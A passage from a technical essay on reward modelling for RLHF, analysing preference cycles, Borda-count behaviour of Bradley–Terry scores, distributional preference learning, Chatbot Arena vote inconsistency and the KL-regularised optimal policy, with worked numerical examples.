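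The order of the data could also matter, because training processes labels a few at a time. Suppose a model trains on the unanimous cycle one label at a time, always in the order A over B, B over C, C over A, and each step changes the two scores by 0.1 times the force from that label. The scores never settle at the exact tie. After many passes, each pass ends with B and C level and A about 0.05 below them, because A lost the last comparison. If the sequence ended with A over B, B would be lowest.

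Halving the step size roughly halves this gap, so the usual practice of shrinking the steps towards the end of training should make it very small, though it would still determine which response scores higher. Shuffling the labels on each pass, which is also common, would make the outcome random. The arithmetic is exact for free scores, but its relevance to large reward models is again inferred. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same labels with several random seeds and count how often the highest-scoring response in each cycle changes.

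There is better evidence for shared features such as length. Xing cites research by Singhal and colleagues as documenting that reward models absorb surface regularities like response length. That research concerns reward models in general, but the loss function makes it plausible that the finding extends to cycles. When the three scores are equal, the labels in a balanced cycle all push with the same force. The differences in length around the loop add up to zero, so the cycle exerts no net push on the weight the model gives to length, and the other training data determine that weight.

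The earlier model that sees only length had a margin of 0.85 after the longer response won 70 of 100 pairs. If the length difference in those pairs is one unit, adding a unanimous cycle whose responses have lengths of 2, 1 and 0 units lowers the margin only to about 0.80, so the model still ranks the cycle's responses by length. That ranking satisfies two of the three labels if A is the longest and C the shortest, but only one if C is the longest and A the shortest.

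A dataset can pass a check of its cycle sums even if annotators are biased toward something like a familiar format. Xing shows that if annotators give equal attention to every pair and add a fixed bonus to each response for such a feature, one score per response fits their preferences perfectly. That score is the true reward, scaled by attention, plus the bonus. It ranks a worse response above a better one whenever the worse response's bonus is larger by more than the scaled difference in reward.

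## Two groups of annotators pooled into one reward

The cycle in the three-person example of Munos and colleagues is known as the Condorcet paradox in social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The cycle can arise because a different pair of people forms the majority in each comparison.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when the camps differ in size. Suppose a population has three camps, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Only the second camp prefers B to A, so a majority prefers A to B as long as that camp is smaller than half the population. The same reasoning applies to B over C and C over A. The majorities therefore form a cycle whenever no camp reaches half, for example with shares of 45%, 35% and 20%.

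Two groups of annotators, each with its own ranking, can't produce a majority cycle, because the larger group is the majority on every pair. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on their pooled labels can still rank the responses in an order that neither group holds.

### When scores can respect every majority

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if no pair is tied, a reward can agree with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Agreement requires only that the response a majority prefers gets the higher score, whatever the size of the margin. A cycle makes this impossible because each response in it would have to score higher than itself. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so one can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest. This condition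 is much weaker than the zero cycle sums that an exact Bradley–Terry fit needs.

Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, and A, B and C form a cycle, or A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle. Checking every triple is therefore enough to tell whether a reward can agree with every majority.

Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely a cycle is when at least three annotators rank n responses. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking and draws it independently of the others, in one of two ways. Under "impartial culture", every ranking is equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. In both cases the probability of at least one cycle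 is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. The Luce result also requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits, and its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

The number of responses affects this result much more than the number of annotators. When three annotators rank at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings make a given triple of responses cyclic, or 5.6%. Larger odd-sized panels raise this only to about 8.8%. But nine responses contain 84 triples, so three annotators produce 4.7 cyclic triples on average. With 300 responses, the chance that they produce no cycles is below 0.4%.

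These cycles appear in the panel's preferences but not in those of the population it was drawn from. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B with probability equal to A's share of the combined weight of A and B, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores equal to the log weights would therefore fit the population perfectly. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never does.

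Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. Their theorems support this for majority votes in a small panel that ranks many responses. The theorems don't establish that cycles persist when developers collect more labels on the same responses. Cycles persist only if the population contains groups with different rankings, as in the Condorcet paradox. Both of their assumptions rule out such groups by drawing everyone's ranking from the same distribution.

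### Why pooled labels rank responses by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) model labels from any mixture of people or criteria. The value of a response depends on a hidden context as well as on the response, so it can differ between annotators. The proportion of labels that favour A over B is an average over the hidden contexts. They prove that the scores fitted by Bradley–Terry training rank the responses by Borda count, as in Xing's example, if pairs are drawn uniformly, labels are unlimited and the model can give each response any score.

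The proof extends the balance rule. With a penalty of strength λ on large scores, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response a,

λr(a) + (expected wins of a under the scores) = (actual wins of a),

where "wins" means the sum of the response's win probabilities against the others. The left side depends only on r(a) and on the full set of scores, and it rises as r(a) rises. Two responses therefore have the same order in their scores as in their actual wins. Nothing in this argument requires the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford all knew the identity between expected and actual wins, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), but they assumed that the formula was true.

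Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The larger group prefers A to both other responses, so A is the Condorcet winner. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%. B's is higher because 40% of annotators prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. C's average win rate is 20%.

| Pair | Larger group | Smaller group | Pooled labels | Prediction of the fitted scores |
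|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 100% | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. B leads A by 0.305, so the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% chose A. No annotator holds the resulting order, B, A, C. A policy optimised hard against these scores would concentrate on B. In general, if a share q of annotators belongs to the first group, A's Borda count is q and B's is 1 − q/2, so A scores highest only when q exceeds two thirds.

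Liu and colleagues use this example with five annotators, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents it as a vote on colours. Red gets seven pairwise wins and blue gets six, although three of the five voters like blue best. The paper calls the outcome counterintuitive and expresses doubt that it reflects the group's preferences.

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, which the labels don't record. If the larger group finds A slightly better than B and the smaller group finds A useless, B may well be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where A is better on average. In their example, 60% of annotators value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A's average value is 6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, but the win rates are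 almost the same as in Xing's example, so the Bradley–Terry model again ranks B first.

No method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. B has the higher average value, yet the labels split evenly. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, A has the higher average value and the labels still split evenly. Numerical ratings would distinguish the two cases if annotators used the scale in the same way.

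The Borda count can also be read as an average of percentiles. A response's percentile for one annotator is the share of responses it beats in that annotator's own ranking, and its score is the average over annotators. Each annotator can therefore give a response no more than the top percentile, however badly they need it. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most of them prefer other content, so the reward falls for information that matters a great deal to a minority. The same cap limits how far a small group with extreme tastes can pull the scores, which may be an advantage.

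Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda order matches the order of average values if the hidden context adds random variation to each response's value, drawn independently from the same distribution. The Bradley–Terry formula rests on a similar assumption, and groups with opposite views violate both.

### What else changes the Borda winner

Adding near-copies of a response can change the ranking. If the dataset contains four responses like A and one each like B and C, the A-like responses average a 54% win rate and B averages 52%, so an A-like response now ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a clone effect and suggests that Borda's tendency to favor broadly acceptable second choices may also explain why some chatbots feel like a "safe average". The arithmetic makes that explanation plausible, but it is predicted from the loss function, not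 measured in any chatbot.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of Borda voting. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, the win rates would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A, the group's favourite, would come first. To do this deliberately, the group's members would need to know roughly what the other annotators think and which kinds of response compete with their favourite. The risk is therefore probably greatest when an organised group supplies many of the labels.

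The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward that is a linear function of fixed features cannot implement the Borda count in general. A large neural network is far more flexible, but it still shares weights between responses, so its scores tend towards the Borda order, but the theorem does not guarantee that they reach it.

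More pairwise labels would not reveal who the groups are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, if half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. Full rankings would distinguish these two populations, because everyone in the first ranks B second and everyone in the second ranks C second.

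### Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset to test the effect of a hidden criterion. Anthropic's annotators had judged some of its pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful.

The first attempt failed because the prompt usually indicated which criterion the annotators had used. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, so the reward models learned to score responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and the rest by helpfulness. To remove this cue, the researchers chose half the data at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel it by the opposite criterion. As a check, they also had GPT-3.5 label pairs by the original criterion. It agreed with the human label 63% of the time, which they describe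 as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

They fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful response, taken from existing outputs of ChatGPT and Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test pairs for which it gives the higher score to the response that annotators judged more helpful.

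| Training labels | Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

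The single reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher on 47 of the 187 prompts, compared with 7 for the model trained on harmlessness alone. Reading the Borda count as a percentile suggests how this can happen. Suppose a harmful answer is more helpful than 90% of responses and safer than 5%, while a bland refusal is more helpful than 5% and safer than 80%. With equal weight on the two criteria, the harmful answer averages 47.5% and the refusal 42.5%.

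This training did not involve a chatbot, so the jailbreak rate measures what a reward model would favour, not what a trained policy would write. The researchers were also partly responsible for the criterion being hidden, since the prompt largely revealed it in the original data.

### Scores with a spread

The last four rows of the table come from the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning. It gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of one number. The mean-and-variance version resembles the model of that kind in *Diverging Preferences*, but it needs only ordinary "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The probability that A beats B is

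Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

To detect hidden context in a whole dataset, the researchers calculated r², the share of total variation in value due to differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spread within each response.

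| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest on the mixed labels, as it should be. But the categorical model's r² on the harmlessness labels alone was 0.53, the same as the other version's r² on the mixture. A developer with only the mixed dataset would therefore struggle to tell from r² whether it contained a hidden criterion.

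Predicting distributions alone slightly raised the jailbreak rate, to 30.5% and 32.1%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. The improvement came from scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which its reward would exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger spread, so the refusal had the higher 1st percentile.

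With 187 prompts, the drop from 25.1% to 13.4% for the categorical model is probably real, but the drop to 20.3% for the other version is a difference of nine prompts and could be chance. The penalty works here because the two criteria disagree most about harmful answers. On other topics, the penalty would lower the score of anything that divides annotators, including the Pell Grant information.

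These 2023 results come from a small model, and later work has qualified the method more than confirmed it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) simulated labels from four annotators with different reward functions. Distributional preference learning detected the overall uncertainty but could not separate the four. The paper's own method recovered each of them by inferring a hidden variable and scoring responses conditional on it. The similar models in *Diverging Preferences* also detected real disputes only weakly.

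A more basic problem is that the labels may not determine the variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that different combinations of means and variances can give the same preference probabilities. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0. If A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has none, the formula gives A an 84% chance of winning. If the standard deviations are swapped, the chance is still 84%. The cautious scores are −1.33 for A and 0 for B in the first case, and 1 for A and −2.33 for B in the second, so the same labels support opposite rankings. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities but may not remove the ambiguity. The paper adds two coarse anchors as outside constraints and proves that they determine both the means and the variances.

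### When each pair has one label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about Condorcet winners. They ask why RLHF works well in practice if Borda count breaks so many of the standards of social choice theory, and they answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, they prove, Bradley–Terry training has two properties:

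- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities on all pairs form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

The scores still fail a third standard, majority consistency, which requires the highest score to go to any response that more than half the annotators rank first. Xiao and colleagues regard this standard as ill-defined here because, with one label per pair, annotators need not have a complete ranking.

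The proof relies on the Borda theorem. With one label, the proportion that prefers A to B is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is simply its number of wins divided by its number of comparisons. A Condorcet winner in such data has won every comparison and must come first. In the 60–40 example, by contrast, A is the Condorcet winner but loses 40% of its labels against each rival. (As with any unbeaten response, only a penalty or early stopping keeps its score finite.)

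The two results are therefore mathematically consistent but refer to different majorities. Xiao and colleagues use the majority of the recorded labels, which is one person's opinion when a pair has only one label. Suppose a different annotator, chosen at random from the 60–40 population, labels each of the three pairs. The label on B and C always favours B, and the other two labels each favour A with probability 60%.

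| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 36% | A |
| B over A, A over C, B over C | 24% | B |
| B over A, C over A, B over C | 16% | B |
| A over B, C over A, B over C | 24% | three-way tie |

In each of the first three rows, the response that wins all its recorded comparisons ranks first, as Xiao and colleagues prove. In the fourth row, the labels form a cycle. Across all four rows, A, the population's Condorcet winner, comes first in only 36% of datasets, and B in 40%. If one annotator labelled all three pairs consistently, A would come first 60% of the time.

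The outcome changes if the model can't tell similar prompts apart, as in the earlier case of 100 similar pairs. If each of 1,000 prompts had an A-like, a B-like and a C-like response, the labels would split about 60–40, 60–40 and 100–0, and the best-fitting scores would again put B about 0.3 above A. With one label per pair, the model learns the population's Borda order if it generalises across prompts, and the order of the recorded labels if it memorises them.

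Neither set of assumptions exactly describes a real dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited labels on uniformly drawn pairs, which no developer has for individual responses. Their theorem applies better to broad kinds of response, such as refusals or long answers, which recur across thousands of prompts and annotators. It also fits datasets with several labels per pair, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, when developers train on every label.

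Xiao and colleagues' assumption of one label per pair fits data in which one person judges all the pairs for a prompt. They cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its labelling, in which annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. A ranking can't contain a cycle, however, so this example supports the assumption but not their further suggestion that a prompt's labels may be cyclic. In public datasets with a single pair per prompt, their theorem holds trivially because the chosen response has won its only comparison.

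The theorem alone does not explain why RLHF works. It guarantees that the scores agree with the labels developers collected, but a different annotator could have reversed many of those labels. It also does not cover responses that nobody compared, which make up almost everything a policy generates.

Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour they prove as largely a by-product of saving money on labels, and expect it to disappear if developers start to collect several labels per pair. For that case they propose training on majority labels. If every pair has been labelled, the fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, and a Condorcet winner always comes first. In the 60–40 example, A would have two such wins, B one and C none. The smaller group's preferences would have no effect on the scores, even if that group made up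 49% of the annotators.

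## How much of a real dataset no single score can fit

Most of the cycles discussed so far came from worked examples or datasets built to contain them. In ordinary preference data, counting cycles is a poor way to measure how badly scores fit. Okahara and colleagues point out that the number of cyclic triples need not rise steadily as preferences move further from a consistent order. Xing's example with majorities of 60%, 60% and 88% contains no cycle, yet no scores can fit it exactly, and the best-fitting ones rank the wrong response first.

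### Splitting the log odds in two

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a measure based on the size of the inconsistency. Each link of the comparison graph has a number for the strength of the preference between its two responses, here the log odds. The Hodge decomposition, a result from geometry, splits these numbers into the margins of one set of scores and a remainder, the cyclic component. An ordinary regression finds the scores by minimising the squared differences between their margins and the log odds. When annotators compare every pair equally often, this gives the same split as the averaging behind the hybrid model of Huang and colleagues. The regression also works when some pairs are missing or have more labels than others.

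The table splits Xing's example, with all values in multiples of his small number ε.

| Pair | Observed log odds | Margin of the scores | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −0.67 | 1.67 |
| B over C | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| C over A | −1 | −2.67 | 1.67 |
| Sum of squares | 27 | 18.67 | 8.33 |

The squares of the two parts always add up to the squares of the observed values, so we can compute the cyclic part's share of the total. That share is 31% in this example, 11% for the three 75% preferences that form no cycle, and 100% for a cycle of equally strong preferences.

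Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking the scores produce. A large remainder means the ranking describes the data badly, but it doesn't mean the labels are wrong.

They also divide the cyclic component by the loops that produce it. Some of it comes from triangles of responses that annotators compared directly. In their example, people's preferences may be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers the expensive group to the cheap one. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them.

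The rest comes from longer loops that triangles do not fill in. Suppose annotators compare four responses only with their neighbours in a ring, and two thirds prefer each response to the next. The log odds around the ring sum to 2.77, but there is no triangle to check. Okahara and colleagues note that this kind of inconsistency cannot occur when every pair has been compared. A search for cyclic triples can miss it in sparse data.

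### The one-eighth rule

The cyclic component also shows how much extra loss a reward model has to accept. Suppose the observed log odds for a pair are u and the model's margin is v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero at v = u, where its slope is also zero, so for small errors it depends only on its curvature. The curvature is σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which equals ¼ at even odds. Half the curvature times the squared error gives (u − v)²/8. Xing proves that when all preferences are close to 50%, the lowest average divergence that any scores can reach is therefore

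unavoidable loss ≈ ⅛ × (average squared cyclic component),

where the average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons. A balanced cycle of three responses gives an easy check, because its best scores are equal and the exact loss follows from the proportions.

| Share holding each preference | Cyclic component per link | One-eighth rule | Exact unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
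| 2/3 | 0.69 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.151 | 0.131 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.603 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.639 | 0.637 |

Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The rule is accurate for moderate majorities but useless for near-unanimous ones, where its estimate exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss from guessing. It never underestimates the loss, because the curvature is at most ¼ everywhere. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves an upper bound with the same factor of one eighth for preferences of any strength.

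Some datasets have no cyclic component because of how developers made them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can fit the labels perfectly if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. Suppose a strong model writes A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a weak model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the developer always labels the strong model's response as chosen. The best score for each response is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's frequency to the weak model's, which is ln 3 for A, 0 for B and ln 0.2 for C. These scores reproduce every proportion in the data. A perfect fit to such a dataset is not evidence that people's preferences are consistent, because nobody compared the responses.

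### Chatbot Arena votes

Votes on Chatbot Arena, unlike most reward data, contain many loops. Xing analysed a public release of 57,477 votes between 64 models. He dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. He then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining pairs. This left 32 models, 74 of the 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes.

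The dataset has observed log odds for 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Connecting all the models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 closes another loop. Scores can set only 31 margins independently, so they will almost certainly misfit some of the 74 log odds. Xing found that the cyclic component, which no set of scores can fit, accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log odds.

Chance alone would produce some of this cyclic share. With about 200 votes per pair, the log odds have a standard error of around 0.14, so they would not sum to zero around a loop even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true. To allow for this, Xing used a parametric bootstrap. He fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, used the fitted probabilities to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes for each pair, and calculated the cyclic share of each. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95%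 of them were below 3.5%. Fewer than one in a hundred reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the scores' fit with that of a separate win rate for every pair, gave nearly the same result. The statistic was 70.6, compared with an average of about 43 from sampling noise alone (p = 0.007).

The misfit is statistically significant but small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit (0.693 nats) is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The one-eighth rule predicts a similar loss, 0.0038 bits, even though its proof assumes nearly even odds and the largest log odds were near 1.8. Part of the 0.0034 is noise. Xing's rough correction subtracts the 43 expected by chance from the 70.6, which leaves a real misfit of about 0.0013 bits. Under the one-eighth rule, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a win rate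 near 50%. On a balanced cycle with two-thirds majorities, the best scores lose 0.082 bits per comparison, about 60 times the corrected misfit.

No single cycle stands out. The most extreme triangle was about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many. The evidence comes from the combined excess over all the loops.

### How firm the Arena result is

The result holds at different cut-offs for the number of votes per pair, with p = 0.046 at 50 votes and 0.008 at 200. It depends more on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, p rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when a lower cut-off also includes pairs with few comparisons.

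Counting ties this way pulls every win rate towards 50%. A model with 100 wins, 50 losses and 50 ties has log odds of 0.69 from the decisive votes alone and 0.51 with the ties included. If 31% of the votes on every pair were ties, counting them would change the win rates as much as flipping 15.5% of the decisive votes at random. Xing describes the ties as a mass of uninformative labels that dilutes the signal. That is plausible, since a hurried voter may press the tie button without reading closely, but a tie can also be a careful judgement that the two answers are equally good. The theory doesn't settle which way of counting ties is right, so the evidence against a single score is moderate.

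The bootstrap also assumes every vote is an independent draw. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's vote data do not identify the voters and that one person may have cast several votes. If a few people supplied many of the votes on some pairs, the real data would vary more than the simulations do, and the true p-value would be higher than 0.008.

A more serious limitation for reward modelling is that this analysis compares whole chatbots. A win rate between two chatbots averages over every prompt and voter, which can hide cycles. Suppose two thirds of voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on coding questions, and two thirds have the opposite preferences on creative writing. With equal numbers of votes on each subject, every pooled win rate is 50% and the cyclic component is zero. But a reward model that scores individual answers would have an unavoidable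 loss of 0.057 nats per comparison on both subjects.

Averaging over prompts can also create a cycle that no single prompt contains, just as pooling people with consistent rankings can. If the chatbots' ranking depended on the subject, a reward model that sees the prompt could fit the ranking for each subject without error. Xing acknowledges that pooling over prompts and annotators could have produced the cyclic component he found, so his figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a reward model's misfit. Arena records the language and task category of each vote, so researchers could repeat the measurement within each language or task, though with fewer votes and more noise.

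### Responses that the model cannot tell apart

Dong and colleagues study the misfit in individual responses. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that list, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. The embedding determines which disagreements between annotators can affect the scores.

They define excess loss as the loss above what a model would have if it knew every preference probability exactly. They prove that it splits into two terms:

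excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The calculation starts by replacing each pair's preference probability with the average over all the pairs the model can't distinguish from it. The embedding loss is the divergence between the true probabilities and these averages. The agreement cost is the divergence between the averages and the model's predictions. The two sum exactly to the divergence between the true probabilities and the predictions, because the model must make the same prediction for every pair it can't distinguish, so only their average affects how well that prediction fits.

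Their worked example is again the two-thirds cycle. Response A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). Suppose the model's only input is the first feature. It then can't distinguish A from C, so it must predict 50% for C over A, although two thirds of annotators prefer C. B loses to A with probability 2/3 and beats C with probability 2/3, so its average against the merged pair is also 50%. Equal scores match all of these averages, so the agreement cost is zero. With both features, the model can distinguish the three responses, but no scores can match all three preferences in the cycle. The table gives both terms, in nats per comparison of two different responses.

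| Features visible to the model | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The total loss is the same in every row, and using more features only changes which term contains it. Dong and colleagues instead present this as a tradeoff, in which a coarse embedding fails by merging responses and a fine one fails by exposing the cycle.

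This is an instance of a general limit on the tradeoff. A model that can distinguish more responses can still give them equal scores, so its best scores fit the preferences at least as well as those of a model with a coarser embedding. The agreement cost can therefore rise by no more than the embedding loss falls, if training finds the best scores and the loss is measured on the full set of preferences.

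### Experiments with larger embeddings

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on one synthetic dataset and three real ones. The synthetic annotators belonged to several types, whose preferences combined a consistent ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and random variation. The real datasets were:

- Jester, which contains people's ratings of jokes.
- Sushi, which contains people's rankings of kinds of sushi.
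- MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of multi-turn chatbot conversations.

The researchers turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. They embedded the real items with two pretrained text encoders and gave the synthetic items random binary codes. At each embedding size, they grouped items with indistinguishable embeddings and fitted one Bradley–Terry score per group.

As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all four datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, although for MT-Bench the paper says only that this may be the case. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of values, so it is hard to say how deep the minimum is.

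The theory predicts the falling and rising terms, but the minimum in their total needs another explanation, because the best possible total cannot rise as groups split into smaller ones. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. If the fitting stopped before reaching the best scores, the shortfall could grow with the number of groups. Random error in the estimates could also contribute.

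They ran the same analysis for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The policy's changes from its starting point imply a reward for each response. The researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so nothing adjusted the scores to the larger embedding. The total can rise in that case, but a rise is little evidence of what happens when developers train a policy with a larger embedding.

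Sampling noise is another difficulty, especially for pairs that few people judged. Smaller groups have fewer comparisons each, and Xing's simulations show that noisy win rates produce a cyclic component even where the true preferences have none. Dong and colleagues report no correction for this noise.

The preferences in Jester and Sushi also differ from reward data. Each person's ratings or rankings are consistent, so every cycle in the pooled data must come from combining people with different tastes. This is evidence that pooling real tastes produces preferences that no single score can fully fit, but jokes and sushi are very different from answers to prompts.

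### How far the lower bound reaches

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the excess loss that depends on the average squared error from merging responses and on how often three randomly drawn responses form a cycle with majorities above a chosen threshold. For the two-thirds cycle with both features visible, the bound is a little under a third of the actual loss. The bound shows that some loss must remain, but the loss does not necessarily rise with embedding size when the bound does.

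The theorem also covers only scores whose predictions on each pair are no more confident than the annotators' preferences. The best-fitting scores can break this condition, which Dong and colleagues describe as mild. For the three 75% preferences without a cycle, the best scores predict that 82% of annotators prefer A to C, outside the permitted range of 25% to 75%. The bound still holds in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

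A further result is meant to show that cycles become more visible as embeddings improve. It guarantees a minimum frequency of cycles, reduced by a multiple of the merging error. That multiple is 300 if the cycles have majorities of at least 70% and the embedding only has to preserve majorities of 60%. In that case, the result guarantees nothing unless the typical merging error is below about three percentage points, even if every triple of responses forms a cycle.

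For large reward models, the decomposition is more informative than the bound. A large language model can tell almost any two responses apart, so its embedding loss is probably small, and nearly all the excess loss left after ideal training is agreement cost. A larger model can't remove the agreement cost, because it still gives each response only one score. The agreement cost depends on how often people's preferences among answers to the same prompt fail to fit scores, and neither Dong and colleagues nor Xing measured this on data that developers use to train reward models.

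### What an average can hide

Xing's measurement of about 0.0013 bits per comparison, after correction for noise, is the only figure for the size of the misfit. If the misfit in reward data were equally small and evenly spread, it would hardly matter, since errors of two percentage points rarely change which response scores higher. But the same average could come from a dataset in which one prompt in 60 has a balanced two-thirds cycle and the rest have none. On those prompts, the best-fitting scores are tied, and small chance differences in training decide which response scores higher.

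The loss on a whole dataset can't distinguish these two situations, and single prompts usually have too few labels to do so. In a two-thirds cycle, the log odds sum to 2.08. With n labels on each of the three pairs, the standard error of that sum is √(13.5/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the cycle at the usual 5% significance level, developers would need about 25 labels per pair, or 75 for the prompt, but a typical prompt in reward data has one comparison.

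## What a policy does with a small or arbitrary reward margin

A margin of 0.4 between two responses means that the reward model expects about 60% of annotators to prefer the higher-scoring one. A policy trained on that margin may write the higher-scoring response 98% of the time. How far it goes depends mainly on the coefficient β in KL-regularised optimisation, where developers maximise

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference model).

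The reference model is normally the language model as it was before this stage of training, and the penalty keeps the policy from drifting far from it.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Suppose the policy shifts a small amount of probability ε from response B to response A. Its average reward changes by ε(r(A) − r(B)). The penalty changes by εβ times the difference between ln(π(A)/ref(A)) and ln(π(B)/ref(B)), where π is the policy's probability for a response and ref is the reference model's. At the optimum no such shift helps, so the two changes are equal. Rearranging gives

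π(A)/π(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Each response's probability is proportional to ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), so a reward margin of d between any two responses multiplies their relative odds by e^(d/β).

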